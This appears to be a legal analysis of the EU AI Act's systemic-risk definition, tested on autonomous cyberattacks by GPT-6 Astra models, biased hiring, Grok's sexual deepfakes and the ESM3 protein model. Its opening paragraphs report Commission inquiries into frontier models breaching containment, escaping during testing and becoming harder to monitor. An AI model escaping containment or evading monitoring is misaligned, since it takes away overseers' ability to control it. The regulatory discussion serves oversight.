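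In November, the Commission described further questions that the scientific panel had contributed to. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to report every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and safety practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

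The question about changed risk assessments concerns the central duty in Article 55(1)(b). Answering it doesn't require an argument about Article 3(65), because the Code already treats loss of control as a systemic risk. The public dispute is instead about coverage. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape during testing, and some lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes them.

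The companies' argument has merit because Article 3(63) excludes models used for research or development before release. The Commission can reply that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's "development", and that its guidelines treat a model as the same model from pre-training onwards. That reply is fairly strong if the company released the model, whether before or after it escaped. It is much weaker for an experimental model that never reached the market, because such a model has no provider as the Act defines the term.

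*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 6 December 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open investigations into both companies in December or January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets the rules for such proceedings. Before opening proceedings, the European Commission can take urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and a provider appears to have broken the Act. It doesn't have to show that the danger meets the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The definition matters again after a case closes, because one ground for reopening the case is a "significant change to the systemic risks"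 that the model poses.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation under Annex XIII or any decision on a provider's attempt to remove a model from the systemic-risk tier. Contested classifications could easily go unnoticed. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a model whose provider objected successfully would simply not be on it.

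The lack of designations is not very surprising. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that in July 2025 the Commission was counting on qualified alerts from the scientific panel during the year before the Commission's full powers began. But the Commission appointed the panel's experts only in June 2026, so they could have sent alerts for at most the last two months of that period. Designation is also less urgent while most of the models that worry the Commission exceed 10^25 FLOP anyway.

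The most demanding duties still depend on providers' own declarations, as an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, points out. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as compute use. The concern is justified, because a provider that reports a training run of 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP avoids the presumption, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the true figure was 1.2 × 10^25.

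No model seems to have gained or lost its status through a change in the threshold either, since the consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original figure of 10^25. The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act. If it raised the threshold to 10^26, the company with the 2.3 × 10^25 model would no longer need to argue that its model doesn't belong in the tier. A model trained with the same compute that did match the most advanced models would stay in the tier under Article 51(1)(a), but the Commission would have to prove that it belonged there.

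## What happens when the elements are applied to real cases?

The disputes about Article 3(65) matter only if they change whether a real risk counts as systemic. The four cases below follow the order of the definition: specificity, market impact, reach or negative effects, and propagation. They start from the readings a court would most likely adopt, under which a risk is "specific" if it is markedly higher in the most advanced models (the level reading) and a market impact is always required (the causal reading).

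### Breaking into a company network

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The institute hadn't planted a way in. It spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to Constantin (*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026), and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

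| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's abstract, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do, because the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

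Testing without safeguards is the right way to assess specificity, which depends on what a model can do. The missing defenders and the setup error matter more because they make it harder to estimate how often a real attack would succeed.

On the level reading, the gap between the models is strong evidence of specificity. But 0% against 100% overstates the difference in danger, because a model that gets most of the way into the network scores the same as one that gets nowhere. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the models on a finer scale, using other cyber tests. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in one set, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and averaged 59% against 27% in another. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges in the first set. GPT-6 Astra therefore does a little more than twice as well on these tests, which is still a significant difference.

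GPT-5.6 Sol is a very advanced model, and OpenAI had rated its cyber capability "High", one level below "Critical". A provider could object that the comparison is therefore between two frontier models, but this doesn't help the provider much, because models further from the frontier would presumably do worse.

The category reading could reverse the result, since it requires a kind of risk that exists only in the most advanced models. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. If the risk is defined as "help with break-ins", it isn't new, and if it is defined as "breaking into a well-secured network unaided", GPT-5.6 Sol has not shown that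 it poses that risk. Under the presence reading, the risk qualifies however it is defined.

In 2025, hackers halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, put the cost to the UK economy at about £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations. A comparable attack on a carmaker in the EU would have a significant impact on the Union market, even if only economic effects count. Such attacks don't require AI, but it could make them cheaper. If only one attempt in 20 succeeded against a defended company, each success would take about $3,400 of computing at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

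That impact would come from negative effects on public security, and on safety if the target were a hospital or a chemical plant, much more than from the model's reach.

The propagation element is slightly harder to apply. The model's ability can pass into every product built on it, and into any stolen copy, so the risk can spread along the value chain. But if the market impact itself has to spread along that chain, as the German text suggests, the element is harder to meet, because a carmaker's suppliers don't obviously belong to that chain. The Code of Practice removes the problem for its signatories, including OpenAI, because it always treats large-scale cyberattacks as a systemic risk.

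This risk is therefore systemic, with about 95% confidence, and specificity is the deciding element. If the definition didn't cover this risk, EU law would still punish the attacker under the 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, and the NIS2 directive would still require many important companies to protect their networks. Neither law requires a model's developer to find out what the model can do before selling it.

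### Choosing whom to hire or lend to

The second case is a widely used model that treats job or loan applicants differently because of their race or sex. The evidence is better for hiring than for lending. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave language models CVs with names that signalled different races and sexes, and asked the models whether to interview each candidate. They tested commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and smaller open models with roughly 24 to 27 billion parameters.

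Telling the models not to discriminate worked in simple versions of the test, but stopped working when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

Other studies have found bias in the opposite direction. In one that Hacker and colleagues cite, Haozhe An and others (2024) had models write emails telling named applicants whether they had the job, and in many settings the models favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones. EU equality law prohibits both kinds of discrimination, but the conflicting results make the risk harder to assess, because it isn't enough for a provider to test for one familiar prejudice.

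On the level reading, the important question is whether the most advanced models are markedly worse. Karvonen and Marks found the same kind of bias in commercial models and in much smaller open ones, which suggests that this risk doesn't depend on a model being at the frontier. Their results can't settle the question for today's models, since every model they tested is now well behind the best.

Hacker and colleagues still conclude that large-scale discrimination is specific to the most advanced models. They rely less on the amount of bias in each answer than on the wider use of these models, the greater trust people place in them, and the subtlety and persistence of their biases. The argument about trust is the most promising. If a recruiter checks an old model's rankings but accepts a new model's without checking them, because the new model is better at the job, the same bias does more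 harm in the new model.

Wider use counts only to the extent that it results from capability, and nobody seems to have measured that extent. Without such evidence, discrimination in hiring and lending probably doesn't qualify under the level reading (about 65% likely). It more clearly doesn't qualify under the category reading, because older models discriminate too, but it easily qualifies under the presence reading.

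The definition's other elements are easier to meet. Hacker and colleagues argue that biased hiring harms the market by matching workers to the wrong jobs, and that biased credit scoring and insurance pricing restrict some groups' access to capital. The size of this harm depends on what counts as a market impact.

Suppose bias in one model causes men to miss out on 50,000 interviews a year across the EU, and one interview in five leads to a job. About 10,000 jobs then go to somebody else. On a purely economic view, most of the loss cancels out, because other people earn the wages. The remaining loss is the cost of worse matches between workers and jobs. At €5,000 a match, that would be €50 million, which is small relative to the Union market. If exclusion from the labour market is itself a market impact, as it is under the moderate version of the broad reading, the relevant figure is the 10,000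 people who missed out on a job because of their sex.

A biased model's impact could be due to its reach or its negative effects on fundamental rights, and both are easy to show for a popular model. Propagation is also easy to show, since a hiring tool or a bank's software inherits the bias of the model it is built on.

Specificity therefore decides this case, and a narrow view of the market could also defeat the claim. Other EU laws address much of the problem. The equality directives ban discrimination by employers on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability. The Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, bans discrimination in the conditions for getting credit and gives consumers a right to human intervention when a lender assesses them automatically. The Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) that producing a credit score can itself be an automated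 decision under the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The AI Act also classifies systems used to recruit people or assess their creditworthiness as high-risk, but the 2026 amendments delayed the duties for these systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Until then, the law mostly applies to the employer or lender after a decision, and an applicant may never learn that a model was involved.

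### Sexual images without consent

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Small image models that are far less capable than frontier models can also alter photographs in this way.

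This comparison makes specificity very hard to prove. The category reading fails immediately. On the level reading, specificity depends on whether a more capable model makes this abuse markedly worse, and most of what made Grok so harmful had little to do with capability. Users could make a request in a few words, under someone's photograph, on a network where the result could spread at once. Weak safeguards added to the harm. Vergnolle reports that Grok's safety team supposedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

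Better models might produce more realistic images or understand requests better, so a provider can't rule out a difference in level. But a forgery made with last year's model harms its victim almost as much as one made with a newer model. The risk therefore probably fails the level reading, with a likelihood of about 80%. It passes the presence reading because the most advanced models can also edit photographs.

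A chatbot that makes images may contain several models, including a separate one that generates the images. Article 3(65) concerns the capabilities of general-purpose models, so the provider has to identify which model poses the risk. If the language model only passes requests to a small image generator, the language model's high scores in mathematics don't show that the image generator is advanced.

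The readings differ again on market impact. On an economic view, it would be difficult to prove, although victims may lose work. The argument is stronger on the moderate broad reading. If women leave social networks because anyone can digitally undress them there, some will lose customers, readers or professional contacts, which could be significant for the Union market at the scale of the Grok episode. On the alternative reading, the harm to privacy, dignity and mental health would suffice on its own.

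Reach and negative effects are both present. Vergnolle cites an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, a figure that presumably includes people outside the EU. The negative effects are mainly on fundamental rights, but also on public health if they cause lasting psychological damage to enough people.

The risk from small models fits the propagation element particularly well, because an open image model can be built into any number of apps. Grok's case fits less well because the images on X spread from user to user, which is not the value chain. Grok's underlying model could still pass the risk on if other companies' products had the same ability. The risk from small models, however, is the least likely to meet the specificity requirement.

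For both kinds of model, the risk from such images probably fails the specificity element of Article 3(65) and so isn't systemic. A Code signatory must still consider the images before reaching that conclusion, because Appendix 1.1 lists them.

Other EU rules are stronger here than the definition. The AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate this material since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The prohibition does not require high-impact capabilities or a market impact, so it can cover a tiny app as well as Grok. A 2024 directive also requires member states to criminalize sharing such deepfakes where this is likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to comply.

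X also has duties under the DSA, which don't depend on its model's capabilities. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission is investigating.

The omission also weakens the presumption in Recital 118 of the AI Act that a platform's work under the DSA can count towards its duties for an embedded model. A regulator can hardly presume that X's reports dealt with Grok's risks when they don't mention Grok.

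The new ban will need enforcement too. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to call the ban a failure. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading.

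### A model that designs proteins

ESM3 is a family of AI models from EvolutionaryScale that work with proteins instead of text. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the missing parts. Scientists can use it to look for new medicines, but some researchers worry that tools like it could also help someone make a biological weapon.

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) want the Commission to give ESM3 that classification. They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, so the title is a little misleading about the current law.

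ESM3 may fall outside the definition regardless of any harm it could cause, because a systemic risk has to come from a *general-purpose* model and ESM3 may not be one. It can predict structures, generate sequences and label a protein's likely function, but it is debatable whether these are the "wide range of distinct tasks" that Article 3(63) requires or several versions of one task.

Qureshi and colleagues have two good textual arguments for counting ESM3 as a general-purpose model. First, Recital 98 says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data through self-supervision at scale, should count as general. Even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. Second, Annex XIII gives "biological sequences" as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, which would be odd if the legislators had only ordinary text and pictures in mind.

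But the Annex applies to models that are already general-purpose. Its drafters may have been thinking of a language model that can also process DNA sequences. Recital 99 supports this reading, since its example of a general-purpose model is a large generative model that produces text, audio, images or video.

The Commission's guidelines are a bigger problem for the proposal. ESM3 probably fails their rule of thumb because it doesn't generate human language. The guidelines use language as a criterion because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across an unusually wide range of subjects. They also say that a model trained specifically to simulate physical systems is not a general-purpose AI model. The guidelines don't bind a court and they leave room for individual assessment, but ESM3 looks much more like the models they exclude than like a chatbot.

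The compute figures need some care. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, which they say learned from 771 billion tokens, the small units into which a model divides its data. A standard estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens:

6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

That is less than a hundredth of the figure in the paper, which is almost certainly for the largest version, with 98 billion parameters. The difference affects the legal argument because the largest ESM3 used about ten times the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's rule of thumb, while the small version, the only one with public weights, seems to fall short of it. Both are far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

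Article 2(6) may be another obstacle, because it excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A provider could argue that protein design is scientific research and development, but it is less clear that the exclusion applies when a drug company pays to use the model to develop a product.

A court would probably find that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model (about 75%). If it disagreed, the remaining elements would look like this.

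Specificity would depend on whether ESM3 increases the danger markedly more than less advanced models do. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective, and they combine practical barriers, such as getting materials and laboratory access, into one step. They also cite Peppin and colleagues (2025), who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world danger. This evidence shows a plausible risk, but it doesn't compare ESM3 with an older protein model, so it doesn't show how much more danger ESM3 adds.

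The category reading would be even harder to satisfy, since other biological models can support some of the same steps. The presence reading would require ESM3 to share a relevant capability with the most advanced general-purpose models, which is plausible now that those models are good at biology.

The market impact element would be easy to meet, because a deliberate epidemic could close businesses across the EU. The impact would come from negative effects on public health rather than from reach, since a specialised model has few users. The open version of the model can be built into other software, so the risk can spread along the value chain, although the French text of the definition supports this better than the German.

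If ESM3 falls outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models, few other rules would apply to it. The EU's export controls cover some biotechnology but, as Qureshi and colleagues note, don't list the weights or software of biological AI models. These controls also wouldn't stop misuse inside the EU. The European Biotech Act could add specific rules, but it is only a proposal.

The AI Act does address ESM3's risks indirectly in one case. If a frontier language model can operate ESM3 as a tool, the language model's provider should consider what the two can do together, because Recital 110 lists access to tools as a factor in systemic risk. This wouldn't cover an expert who uses ESM3 without a language model.

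### The results side by side

The table uses the level and causal readings except where it mentions another. The third column covers both Grok and small image models.

| | Network attacks | Biased hiring and lending | Sexual images without consent | ESM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | yes | probably not | probably not | probably not, because it isn't general-purpose |
| Category reading | depends on the description | no | no | probably not |
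| Presence reading | yes | yes | yes | only if ESM3 is general-purpose |
| Market impact | yes | yes on a broad view, doubtful on an economic one | plausible on a broad view, hard on an economic one | yes, if the danger is real |
| Main cause of the impact | negative effects | reach and negative effects | reach and negative effects | negative effects |
| Propagation | yes | yes | yes for open models, less clear for Grok | probably, for the open version |
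| Systemic risk? | yes | probably not | probably not | probably not |
| Main alternatives in EU law | computer crime law, NIS2 | equality law, GDPR, consumer credit law, high-risk rules from December 2027 | AI Act ban, DSA for X | few |

### Should the definition cover the other three?

Hacker and colleagues would drop both the link to the most advanced models and the market condition. That would remove the main obstacles to treating discrimination and sexual images as systemic risks. It wouldn't be enough for ESM3, which would still have to qualify as a general-purpose model.

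The argument for including discrimination is the strongest. Karvonen and Marks reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 2.5% by changing how open models internally processed information about race and sex. An employer who uses a model through an API can't do this, yet equality law puts the duty not to discriminate on the employer.

A wider definition would probably achieve less for sexual images, because the people who run anonymous "nudification" sites are unlikely to write careful risk assessments. A ban suits a product whose main use is abuse better. Vergnolle goes further and questions whether adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. Her doubt is reasonable in the case of X, which already had to assess its risks under the DSA. But the DSA's duties for very large platforms don't apply to small websites, so the ban fills a gap.

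ESM3 raises a harder policy question because experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Qureshi and colleagues favour designation by the Commission together with revised guidelines. They also mention a slower alternative, which is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. The amendment seems better, because if skill at many tasks within one field were enough for "significant generality", the rules might also catch advanced weather models, even though nobody is proposing to treat those as possible weapons.

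Either change would do more about future models than about the ESM3 weights that are already public.
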